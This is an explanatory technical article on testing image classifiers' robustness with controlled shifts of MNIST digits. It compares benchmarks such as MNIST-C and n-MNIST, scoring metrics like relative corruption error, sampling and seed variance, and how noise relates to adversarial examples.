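# Controlled Image Shifts on MNIST Digits: Noise, Blur, Contrast, Rotation, Inversion and Stroke Thickness as Tests of Robustness

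## MNIST digits and the case for controlled shifts

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. Machine learning researchers have used it since the mid-1990s to train and compare image recognition programs. They also use it to study robustness by altering the images in one known way and measuring how many digits a program still classifies correctly. The usual alterations are added noise, blur, reduced contrast, rotation, inversion of light and dark, and thicker or thinner pen strokes.

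The standard version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, with a light digit on a plain black background. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes how the set was made from black-and-white scans from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hence the name "modified NIST". The makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced grey levels at the edges of the strokes, and placed its centre of mass at the middle of the larger square. As a result, all the digits have roughly the same size and position.

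NIST intended digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner, and programs trained on them made errors on less than 1% of similar digits but about 10% of the students'. To remove this mismatch, the creators of MNIST put digits from both groups into both the training and test sets. Researchers who now alter the test images reintroduce a mismatch whose cause they know.

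### Training, test accuracy and distribution shift

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors on the training images. The weights then stay fixed while the researcher runs the network on test images not used in training. Test accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly.

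MNIST is easy by this measure. In LeCun's 1998 comparison, a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels for each possible digit, had an error rate of 12%. LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 adjustable weights, had an error rate of 0.95%, and its predecessor LeNet-1 reached 1.7% with only 2,600 weights. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models misclassify only a few "pathological" test images.

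Both LeNets are convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to the end of a stroke does so anywhere in the image. In the first layer of LeNet-5, each filter computes a weighted sum over 5 by 5 pixels. Later layers average neighbouring responses and combine them into larger shapes. If a digit moves by a few pixels, the responses move with it, and the averaging makes their exact position matter less.

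That tolerance has limits. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) moved the test digits away from the centre, and the accuracy of a simple CNN fell from 99.22% to 56.33%. Much smaller displacements can matter too. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost procedure used to create MNIST and found a rounding error that leaves the digits half a pixel off centre on average. Training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the standard test images.

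These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as having the same joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y in training and testing. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the chance of each label given the input, does not. For example, a dog in a raincoat looks unlike the dogs in the training set but is still a dog. Under semantic shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" is given an image of a fox. Blurring or tilting a digit is a covariate shift as long as people can still read it.

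### A clean twin for every image

A controlled shift is a distribution shift that a researcher makes by applying a known transformation to existing images. The researcher replaces each pair (x, y) of an image and its label with (T(x), y), where T is a transformation that leaves the label correct. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, build eight versions of MNIST this way. Each version is a domain, a set of images produced under one condition, such as all digits rotated by 20 degrees. The untransformed images are called clean images. Most transformations have a severity, a setting for their strength, such as the angle of rotation or the amount of noise.

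Inversion is a clear example of a controlled shift. With pixel values between 0 and 1, T(x) = 1 − x at every pixel, so light ink on black becomes dark ink on white, while shape, size and position stay the same. Cheng and Li trained a network on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits using empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual method of minimising average error on the training data. It classified 98.40% of the clean test digits correctly but only 9.79% of the inverted ones, about the same as guessing at random among ten digits. Both test sets contain the same handwriting, and the network's weights did not change between the two measurements, so only the inversion can explain the drop in accuracy.

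The same reasoning applies to individual images. Of n test images, let a be the number that the network gets right when clean and wrong after T, and b the number for which the reverse happens. The loss of accuracy is (a − b)/n. The other images don't affect this figure, including the illegible scrawls that the network gets wrong both times. Mu and Gilmer publish sample pairs of original and altered images, with the network's answer for each version and the true label.

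Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Yadav and Bottou work this out for two classifiers on the same digits, and the same algebra applies to one classifier on two versions of the digits. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, so the error bars of two unrelated measurements separate only when the rates differ by about 0.4 points. With paired images, the test is whether a − b is at least 1.7 times the square root of a + b, where a is the number of digits misclassified only after the shift and b the number misclassified only before it. Four additional errors in 10,000, a difference of 0.04 points, can pass this test. Many of the shifts researchers try on digits raise the error rate by whole percentage points, so this precision matters mainly at the weakest settings.

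The argument requires the transformation to be label-preserving, which means that a person still recognises the same digit. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that answers "9" should not be marked wrong. The transformation may also change more than its name suggests. To produce their "thin" domain, Cheng and Li blur the image, replace each pixel with the darkest one near it and then lower the contrast. A poor score on that domain reflects the whole procedure and can't be attributed to thin strokes alone. Even a plain rotation softens the edges slightly, because it has to interpolate between pixels.

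Moving from MNIST to photographs, by contrast, changes many things at once. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced a set of more than 600,000 digits from house numbers in Google Street View. Most come from printed signs. Font, colour and lighting vary widely, some images are badly blurred or distorted, and the digits appear against real backgrounds. The framing also differs, because Netzer and colleagues stretched a box around each digit into a square window and did not centre the digit by its mass. If a network trained on MNIST does badly on these pictures, any of those differences could be responsible, alone or in combination, and the photographs have no matching MNIST images that could help identify the cause.

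The photographs are also harder for people to read. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on them at 98.0%, while *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that people recognise essentially all MNIST digits. So part of any drop in the network's accuracy would come from the harder images and have little to do with what it learned from MNIST.

Researchers also make the case for controlled shifts outside image recognition. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which covers predicting how things such as vehicles will move, splits an existing collection of scenarios into a training set and a test set of unusual scenarios. It keeps format and quality fixed, "making the induced shift the only variation". This is a weaker control than in the digit tests, because the test scenarios have no clean versions for comparison. Wibowo (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional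 Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, adds a reason to report each shift separately. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the ranking of methods changed depending on which component shifted. A method that copes with one shift may fail under another, so a claim of robustness ought to name the shift tested.

### Why digits, and what they leave open

Much of MNIST's appeal is practical. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, point to its small greyscale images, manageable ten-class problem, low computing and memory requirements, and long record of earlier results for comparison. At one byte per pixel, an altered copy of the test set takes less than 8 megabytes. A researcher can readily try a transformation at twenty severities and repeat the experiment with freshly trained networks. Mu and Gilmer likewise justify using MNIST on the grounds that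 researchers can try things out quickly while a method is still a prototype.

High accuracy on the clean digits also makes it easier to tell how many errors an alteration causes. Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN misclassified only 78 of the 10,000 clean digits. Its accuracy on the 15 alterations in their test averages 90.68%, or about 932 errors per alteration. (Mu and Gilmer give a mean of 91.21%, which includes the clean images.) At most 78 of those errors can be on digits the network already got wrong, so on average at least 850 are new. New errors would be much harder to count on a task where the network already failed a third of the time.

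Errors on MNIST are also easy to inspect. LeCun fit all 82 test digits that one version of LeNet-5 got wrong into a single figure, and a reader can see that some are ambiguous and others perfectly legible. Inspection is essential for altered digits because researchers use it to check that the labels still hold. Mu and Gilmer checked by eye and judged that most of their network's errors were on images that a person would find easy.

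These advantages explain why researchers still use digits even though plain MNIST stopped being a challenge long ago. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes Rotated-Colored MNIST, in which each domain has its own rotation angle and its own strength of association between colour and label. Because the experimenters set both values, they can tell whether a training method has learned the shape of the digits or a shortcut based on colour.

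The drawback of controlled shifts is that they are less realistic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural shifts, which occur in unmodified images from a different source. It describes synthetic shifts as a good starting point because they are "precisely defined and easy to apply to arbitrary images". But a classifier in use has to cope with natural shifts, where T is not specified and several things change at once. The paired comparison, however carefully done, cannot show whether a network that withstands blur and rotation on MNIST will also do better on such images.

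### Altered digits from 1998 to 2026

Researchers altered MNIST digits for years before they used the altered digits to test for distribution shift. In 1998 LeCun used affine distortions (moving, scaling, squeezing and slanting the digit) to add 540,000 distorted copies to the 60,000 training images. Adding transformed copies to the training set is called data augmentation, and it cut LeNet-5's error on the unaltered test digits from 0.95% to 0.8%.

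Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation*, wanted problems harder than MNIST but simpler than photographs of real scenes. They rotated digits by random angles through the full circle, placed random pixels or patches of photographs behind them, and in one set combined rotation with a photographic background. They already used the modern method of perturbing the image x in a pair (x, y) and keeping the label y. However, they altered the training images in the same way as the test images, so their results show how well a network learns a harder task, not how a network trained without rotation handles rotated digits.

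n-MNIST ("noisy MNIST") later added noise and blur. Basu, Karki and colleagues (2015) published it in *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets* as three sets, one with noise, one with motion blur, and one with both noise and reduced contrast. They compared two kinds of network on each set but did not report testing networks trained only on clean digits. Castro and colleagues first released Morpho-MNIST in 2018. It adds thinner and thicker digits and digits with local swellings and fractures, along with software that measures the thickness, length and slant of the strokes.

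Mu and Gilmer built MNIST-C in 2019 to test robustness to distribution shift. They started with 31 alterations and kept 15 that were varied, reduced accuracy and left the digits legible. They applied these to the test set and warned that training on the same alterations would defeat the benchmark's purpose. Cheng and Li's smaller suite, from January 2026, has eight domains: clean, noise, blur, contrast, rotate, invert, thick and thin. Networks train on the first four, and the other four appear only in testing.

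## How the shifted test sets are built and scored

In their 2026 suite, Cheng and Li use one fixed setting for each domain. They enlarge every MNIST digit from 28 by 28 to 32 by 32 pixels, transform it and save it as a greyscale PNG file. They apply the same transformations to training and test images.

| Domain | Transformation | Networks train on it? | Counterpart in MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|
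| Clean | None | Yes | Unaltered digits |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.25, clipped to the range 0 to 1 | Yes | Other kinds of noise (shot, impulse) |
| Blur | Gaussian blur, radius 1.2 | Yes | Additional set only |
| Contrast | Contrast reduced by a factor of 0.4 | Yes | Additional set only |
| Rotate | Turn of 20 degrees, with black filling the corners | No | Main set |
| Invert | Light and dark exchanged | No | Additional set only |
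| Thick | Each pixel takes the brightest value in the 3 by 3 square around it | No | None |
| Thin | Blur, then a minimum filter, then lower contrast | No | None |

A high score on the noisy digits means only that the network learned noise it had already met in training.

The three n-MNIST sets from 2015 keep MNIST's image size and its split into training and test images. According to *The n-MNIST handwritten digit dataset* by Basu, Karki and colleagues, the first set has Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5, the second imitates a camera moving 5 pixels at an angle of 15 degrees, and the third halves the contrast and adds noise at a ratio of 12.

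A signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the image with that of the noise, so a lower number means more noise. Basu and colleagues don't specify whether their ratios are in decibels or how they measured the strength of the image. If 9.5 is in decibels, it corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about 0.11 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 when measured against the actual average power of MNIST images, or about 0.33 when measured against a nominal power of 1. Cheng and Li's 0.25 lies between the two, so we can't tell from the published description which set is noisier.

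For MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer tuned each of 31 candidate corruptions (their word for alterations) to a single severity and then selected 15 by four criteria. Each corruption had to lower accuracy, leave the digit legible and resemble something that could plausibly happen to a real image. The set also had to be broad, so they avoided corruptions that looked alike or hurt the same models in the same way. The 15 are shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, shear, scale, rotation, brightness, translation, stripe, fog, spatter, dotted line, zigzag and Canny edges, which replaces the digit with its outline.

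Mu and Gilmer released the other 16 in a separate file of "leftovers". These include inversion, contrast and Gaussian blur, although the stripe corruption in the main set inverts a vertical band down the middle of the image. A good score on MNIST-C is therefore no evidence about full inversion. The selection also favoured alterations that hurt convolutional networks, so the average over the 15 reflects deliberately hard cases, not the failure rate on altered digits in general.

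### One name, several datasets

Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, reports results on an "MNIST-C" that differs from Mu and Gilmer's 2019 set of the same name, so scores on the two sets can't be compared. Zhang applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark made from photographs, to the MNIST test digits at five severities each, which gives 75 altered test sets. Only six of the 15 (shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness) share a name with a corruption in Mu and Gilmer's main set. Zhang's version includes snow, frost and JPEG compression, but no rotation or translation.

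Other papers add to the confusion. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) describes MNIST-C as having five severity levels, but the 2019 set has one per corruption. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses MNIST-C's severity settings to generate new images of different strengths. Both uses are legitimate if the paper describes what it tested, but the name MNIST-C alone doesn't identify the images. *NMNIST (random noise and impulse noise)* (Li, 2025) has nearly the same name as the older n-MNIST of 2015, but it is an unrelated set of digits with random pixel values at random positions.

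TensorFlow's *mnist_corrupted*, a widely available copy of MNIST-C, contains 60,000 training images as well as the 10,000 test images, plus an "identity" version with no corruption. A researcher who trains on the corrupted training images and reports the test score has measured something quite different from what Mu and Gilmer measured.

The same severity number can also mean different amounts of noise. In YAMLE, a software library with code adapted from ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10 for images up to 32 pixels wide and 0.38 for images at least 65 pixels wide. Cheng and Li's 0.25 would be far above the top of the first scale and in the middle of the second.

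Severity 3 of one corruption also does not match severity 3 of another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to align its severities using two measures of how closely an altered image resembles the original, but its new corruptions were still often harsher at level 5 than the established ones. Inversion shows the problem with such measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, one of the two, is based on the average squared change per pixel. Cheng and Li's noise scores about 15 decibels on it, while inversion scores close to 0, about as bad as possible, even though it loses no information.

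### Which alterations can be undone

Inverting a digit twice returns the original exactly. A mild contrast change can be undone to within rounding error by stretching the grey levels back out, provided that no values were cut off at black or white. Cheng and Li's factor of 0.4 reduces 256 grey levels to about 103, so the restored pixels are off by roughly one level. Rotation is also almost reversible. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees and back blurs it slightly, but the margin around MNIST digits keeps nearly all the ink inside the frame.

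Noise, blur and erosion (the minimum filter used for thinning) destroy information. Nobody can subtract random noise without knowing its values. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, and at a radius of 1.2 it reduces the contrast between alternating black and white rows, the finest pattern an image can hold, to less than one grey level, which rounding then removes. Erosion removes any stroke narrower than the filter, so two different digits can end up as the same image. Thickening causes the opposite problem by filling small gaps and loops.

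When an alteration is reversible, the image still contains everything needed to recognise the digit, so the network's errors come from what it learned. An alteration that destroys information may make some errors unavoidable for any classifier. A reversible shift can still be hard. In Cheng and Li's experiment, the ordinary ERM network got only 9.79% of the inverted digits right, compared with 90.67% of the thickened ones.

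Undoing a reversible alteration before classifying an image works only if the program can identify which alteration was applied. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tried a similar correction for noise on photographs. They ran every image through a denoising program meant to leave clean images almost untouched. The network's overall error score rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the program smoothed away fine detail in images with other corruptions, which cancelled its gains on the noisy ones.

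### Pixel range, clipping and order

A noise level can only be interpreted relative to the pixel scale. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images* (2017) tested MNIST with standard deviations starting at 10, which makes sense only if pixels run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 10 becomes about 0.04, much weaker than Cheng and Li's 0.25. Confusing the scales would invalidate the test, since noise of 0.25 is invisible on the larger scale and noise of 10 completely hides the digit on the smaller one.

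Clipping somewhat lowers the contrast of images in the "noise" domain. Half of the random values that Gaussian noise adds to black pixels are negative, and clipping sets those pixels to 0 but leaves the positive noise in place. With a standard deviation of 0.25, this raises the average brightness of the black background to about 0.10. White strokes fall to an average of about 0.90 because clipping also reduces values above 1 to 1. Without clipping, the average brightness would stay the same, but many pixels would have values that no real image file contains.

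The order of resizing and corruption matters because most settings are in pixels. A blur radius of 1.2 on a 32-pixel image is equivalent to 1.05 on the original 28-pixel image, and a 3 by 3 filter likewise thickens the stroke by a smaller share of the digit's width if applied after enlargement. Interpolation blends noise added before enlargement into soft blobs, while noise added afterward stays sharp. Both orders are in use. TorchUncertainty, a software library for testing reliability, has one tutorial that corrupts images and then resizes them, and another that resizes first.

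When shifts are combined, their order can change the test. Rotating a digit and then inverting it gives an evenly white background. Inverting the digit first, then rotating it and filling the corners with zeros, gives a white background with black corners.

The file format of the saved images can affect scores as much as any of this. ImageNet-C stores its corrupted photographs as lightly compressed JPEGs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found these files significantly harder for models than the same corruptions applied in memory, apparently because compression adds artefacts. Taori and colleagues therefore scored the "in memory" and "on disk" versions as separate shifts. PNG files like Cheng and Li's avoid the problem because PNG compression is lossless.

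### From accuracy drop to relative corruption error

The simplest score is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on transformed images. For Cheng and Li's ERM network on inverted digits, it is 98.40 − 9.79 = 88.61 percentage points. The drop is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for some transformations being harder than others for every model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. Write E(f, c) for the error rate of model f under corruption c, E(f, clean) for its error rate on clean images, and r for the reference model. Then:

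- Corruption error = E(f, c) / E(r, c)
- Relative corruption error = [E(f, c) − E(f, clean)] / [E(r, c) − E(r, clean)]

If a corruption has several severities, its score is the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators. The mean over all corruptions gives one number per model, usually printed as a percentage, with the reference model at 100%.

The two formulas can lead to different verdicts. The reference model for ImageNet-C was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. In the 2019 results, the newer ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. Its mean relative corruption error was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's, because its clean error was much lower (23.9% against 43.5%) and corruption raised it by about as much. Which model is more robust depends on whether one counts all errors on corrupted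 images or only those the corruption adds.

Relative corruption error also has an awkward property: it rewards models that do badly on clean images. A program that guesses digits at random is wrong 90% of the time with or without fog, so its relative corruption error is 0, a perfect score. Zhang's results are much less extreme but go in that direction. Zhang's method has the lowest mean relative corruption error of the models compared, 34.1% against 99.9% for a ResNet-18, and misclassifies 11.7% of the clean digits against the ResNet's 0.9%. Zhang is open about this trade-off. On JPEG compression the method even scores −15%, because it made slightly fewer errors on the compressed digits than on the clean ones. A reader needs the clean error next to the relative score to make sense of either. (Effective robustness, accuracy under a shift beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts,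 adjusts for clean accuracy differently.)

The reference model also varies between papers. Mu and Gilmer used their own simple CNN, Zhang used an adapted AlexNet, and *uTHCD-C* (2026), a similar benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, used VGG16-BN, so a relative score of 100% means something different in each case. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error beside the normalised one, an easy precaution that more papers could take.

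### How one corruption can dominate an average

Mu and Gilmer's 2019 results show how including clean digits affects the average. Leaving them out lowers the simple CNN's published mean from 91.21% to 90.68%. The gap is larger for models that lose more accuracy under corruption. For the first of Mu and Gilmer's adversarially trained networks (trained on small perturbations chosen to make the model fail), the published mean drops from 80.06% to 78.84%.

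Relative corruption error is more fragile. The table below, calculated from Mu and Gilmer's accuracies, compares that adversarially trained network with the simple CNN, the reference model.

| Corruption | Simple CNN's drop (points) | Adversarially trained network's drop (points) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Canny edges | 32.05 | 18.64 | 0.58 |
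| Translation | 42.89 | 44.65 | 1.04 |
| Fog | 7.54 | 33.19 | 4.40 |
| Impulse noise | 4.02 | 40.93 | 10.18 |
| Brightness | 1.90 | 53.76 | 28.29 |
| Mean of all 15 | 8.54 | 19.56 | 4.49 |

The relative error for brightness is (98.40 − 44.64) / (99.22 − 97.32), or about 28.3. The 15 relative errors add up to 67.4, so brightness contributes 42% of the total. Without it, the mean falls from 4.49 to 2.79. The median of the 15 is 1.64, and on five corruptions the adversarially trained network loses less accuracy than the simple CNN.

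The published figure partly reflects a real failure. The network loses more than half of its accuracy when the image gets brighter, probably because it learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold. But the score also magnifies that failure because it divides the network's accuracy drop by the simple CNN's, which is only 1.90 points for brightness, compared with 42.89 for translation. Each extra point of accuracy lost therefore adds 0.53 to the relative error for brightness and 0.02 to the relative error for translation. This gives brightness more than 20 times the weight of translation in the mean, and that weighting comes from the simple CNN's results, not from how common or important bright images are. Dividing the network's average drop by the simple CNN's (19.56 by 8.54) instead gives 2.29, about half the published figure.

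Mu and Gilmer's main conclusion holds on every one of these summaries: the adversarially trained network does worse than the simple CNN. Finer rankings depend on which summary is used. Another of their networks, trained against perturbations produced by a generative network, has a higher mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions than the adversarially trained one (79.95% against 78.84%) but a worse mean relative corruption error (4.97 against 4.49). If brightness is left out, both networks have a mean relative corruption error of about 2.8.

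Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a single domain. Cheng and Li report both the average and the minimum over their four unseen domains, and the two can rank methods differently. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the domain with the highest error, averages 70.52%, ahead of 69.22% for MMD, which encourages the network to represent all domains alike. But on inversion, the worst domain for both, MMD is ahead with 34.21% against 29.76%. Reported averages are also worth recalculating, since Cheng and Li print 87.38% for their own best method, but its four accuracies average 87.88%.

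### Sampling error and repeated training

With n test images and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The margin of error therefore widens as a shift lowers accuracy toward 50%. For 10,000 images, the 95% margin grows from the ±0.2 percentage points already given for 99% accuracy to about ±0.6 at 90% and ±1.0 at 50%. Averaging accuracy over 15 corruptions narrows the margin less than testing 150,000 separate images would, because all 15 versions come from the same 10,000 digits, and a badly written 4 is likely to cause errors in many of them.

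Ratios with small denominators are much less certain. The simple CNN's drop of 1.90 points on brightness has a margin of roughly 0.3 points, even allowing for the pairing of clean and altered images. That margin alone means the relative error of 28.3 could plausibly be from 24 to 34.

These margins don't cover differences between training runs. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the training images, so runs of the same program with different seeds produce different networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with one recipe on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and almost all of that variation was luck with the particular test images. The quarter of the networks that scored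 best on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. But when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, the runs differed substantially in real quality. A shifted test set therefore needs more than one training run, even though one may be enough to estimate accuracy on ordinary test images.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which helped to keep the accuracies close together, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 test digits, that no change to the pixels within a small limit could alter the network's answer. At one limit, the program succeeded for 54.3%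 of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Proofs about worst-case changes are not the same as accuracy on blurred digits, but the result shows that networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ widely in other properties.

The 2015 results on n-MNIST may have this problem. Basu and colleagues trained conventional networks of ten sizes on the noisy digits and published one error rate for each. With 350, 400, 450 and 500 units in each of the two layers, the error rates were 90.31%, 49.27%, 32.26% and 69.68%. On the clean digits, networks of the same sizes had error rates between 1.86% and 1.96%. Size is unlikely to explain such large jumps, and its effect can't be separated from chance without repeated runs. Cheng and Li also report a single accuracy per method and domain, so small differences between their methods deserve little weight. *uTHCD-C*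 has a better design. It trains a fresh model on each of five splits of the data and reports the mean and standard deviation. It also tests on handwriting from 226 writers who do not appear in the training set.

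## Noise and blur

Noise changes each pixel by a random amount, which adds fine detail unrelated to the digit. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine detail that may have helped to identify the digit. Both happen in ordinary cameras and scanners.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

In these formulas, x is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and x′ is its new brightness. "Clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

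- Gaussian noise: x′ = clip(x + σz), where z is a fresh draw for each pixel from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength.
- Shot noise: x′ = clip(k/λ), where k is a random whole number from the Poisson distribution with mean λx.
- Impulse noise: with probability p, x′ is 0 or 1, each equally often; otherwise x′ = x.

Gaussian noise imitates the electronic noise of a sensor, which affects dark and bright areas alike. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons. Its parameter λ is the average number of photons a white pixel collects, so a dim exposure has a small λ and produces a grainy image. Impulse noise imitates faulty sensor elements and transmission errors, and it resembles specks of dust on a scanned page.

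These differences matter more on MNIST than on photographs because about four-fifths of the pixels in an average MNIST image are completely black. The standard deviation of shot noise is √(x/λ), so with λ = 25 a white pixel varies by about 0.2 and the black background doesn't change at all. This probably explains why shot noise lowers accuracy so little in MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN, trained on clean digits, correctly classified 99.22% of clean digits and 98.26% of those with shot noise. Impulse noise, which does put white dots on the background, lowered accuracy to 95.20%, a drop about four times as large.

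A classifier will do badly under Gaussian noise if it relies on small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and under shot noise if it needs strokes to be evenly filled. Impulse noise creates isolated dots as bright as ink, so the classifier has to use the arrangement of bright pixels and not just their presence. Accuracy on clean digits is a poor guide to this last ability. Mu and Gilmer also tested a capsule network, which groups units to represent parts of an object and their positions. It beat the simple CNN on clean digits, with 99.39% accuracy, but classified only 85.45% of digits correctly when they had impulse noise.

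MNIST-C does not include plain Gaussian noise, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* on a network trained on clean MNIST digits. The network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.9% at σ = 0.3, a small loss for noise that looks severe to a person.

### Noise also brightens the background

In the 2026 suite by Cheng and Li, where σ = 0.25, clipping raises the average brightness of black pixels from 0 to σ/√(2π), or about 0.10, and reduces their standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.15. Because most of the image is black, its average brightness rises from about 0.13 to about 0.20.

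A network could therefore fail on these images because the background is grey, even if it is robust to random noise. A control could test this by raising the black pixels to 0.10 and lowering the white ones to 0.90 without adding noise. If the network fails on the control too, the noise is not the main problem.

### How noise passes through a network

The first layer of a network is made up of linear units. Each computes w·x + b, the sum of its pixels multiplied by its weights, plus a constant. Gaussian noise adds σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) to this sum. The draws are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the output is

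σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + …) = σ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The spread is the same whatever the image shows.

Two simple filters show how the weights affect the noise in a filter's output. The first averages a 5 by 5 square of pixels, with weights of 1/25, so ‖w‖ = 0.2. The second subtracts one pixel from the pixel beside it, with weights of +1 and −1, so ‖w‖ ≈ 1.41. On a clean image, the averaging filter outputs 1 inside a large white area, and the difference filter outputs 1 at a sharp edge. Noise with σ = 0.25 gives the averaging filter's output a standard deviation of 0.05 and the difference filter's output a standard deviation of 0.35. Relative to the signal, the noise is seven times larger for the difference filter.

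On a black background, clipping the noise raises the averaging filter's output from 0 to about 0.10, but that output varies by only about 0.03. The difference filter's weights add up to zero, so the brightening cancels out, but its output still varies by about 0.21. The noisy image therefore mainly tests how the averaging filter responds to brightness and how the difference filter responds to noise. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, which leaves small positive responses scattered over the background that resemble faint edges.

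### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a small change chosen to make a classifier fail. Ford and colleagues argued, starting from a single linear unit, that such examples should be expected in a classifier that also makes errors on images with random noise.

Suppose that the unit decides between two labels, and that its output on a clean image is m, where any positive value is correct. The quickest way to make it fail is to change the pixels in the direction opposite to w, and the distance to the nearest error is then d = m/‖w‖. (Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.) Random noise mostly points in directions that don't matter to the unit. It changes the output by σ‖w‖ on average, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. Combining the two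 equations gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of an image's noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the size of the noise does, and is typically σ√n for an image with n values. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is 2.8, so a typical noisy copy is about 12 times as far from the original as the nearest error. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values, it is more than 20 times as far.

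Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. The formula is less reliable for single images. For one photograph of a panda, it put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

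Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean image has an error nearby, because that link depends on the network behaving roughly like a linear unit.

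One adversarially trained MNIST network is a counterexample. It resisted small pixel changes well but classified only 78.2% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It appears to have learned to threshold pixel values, which is easy when nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 removes small changes entirely, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past it. The rest of the network then receives a digit with some 30 white dots around it, which is a form of impulse noise.

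### Gaussian, motion and glass blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a mixture of nearby pixels, or with one of them.

- Gaussian blur: x′ is a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. A pixel at distance r has a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation in pixels.
- Motion blur: x′ is the average of the pixels along a short line of a given length and angle.
- Glass blur: each pixel changes places with a randomly chosen pixel a short distance away.

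Gaussian blur imitates a lens slightly out of focus or a page not lying flat on the scanner. Motion blur imitates a camera or page moving during the exposure, and glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass.

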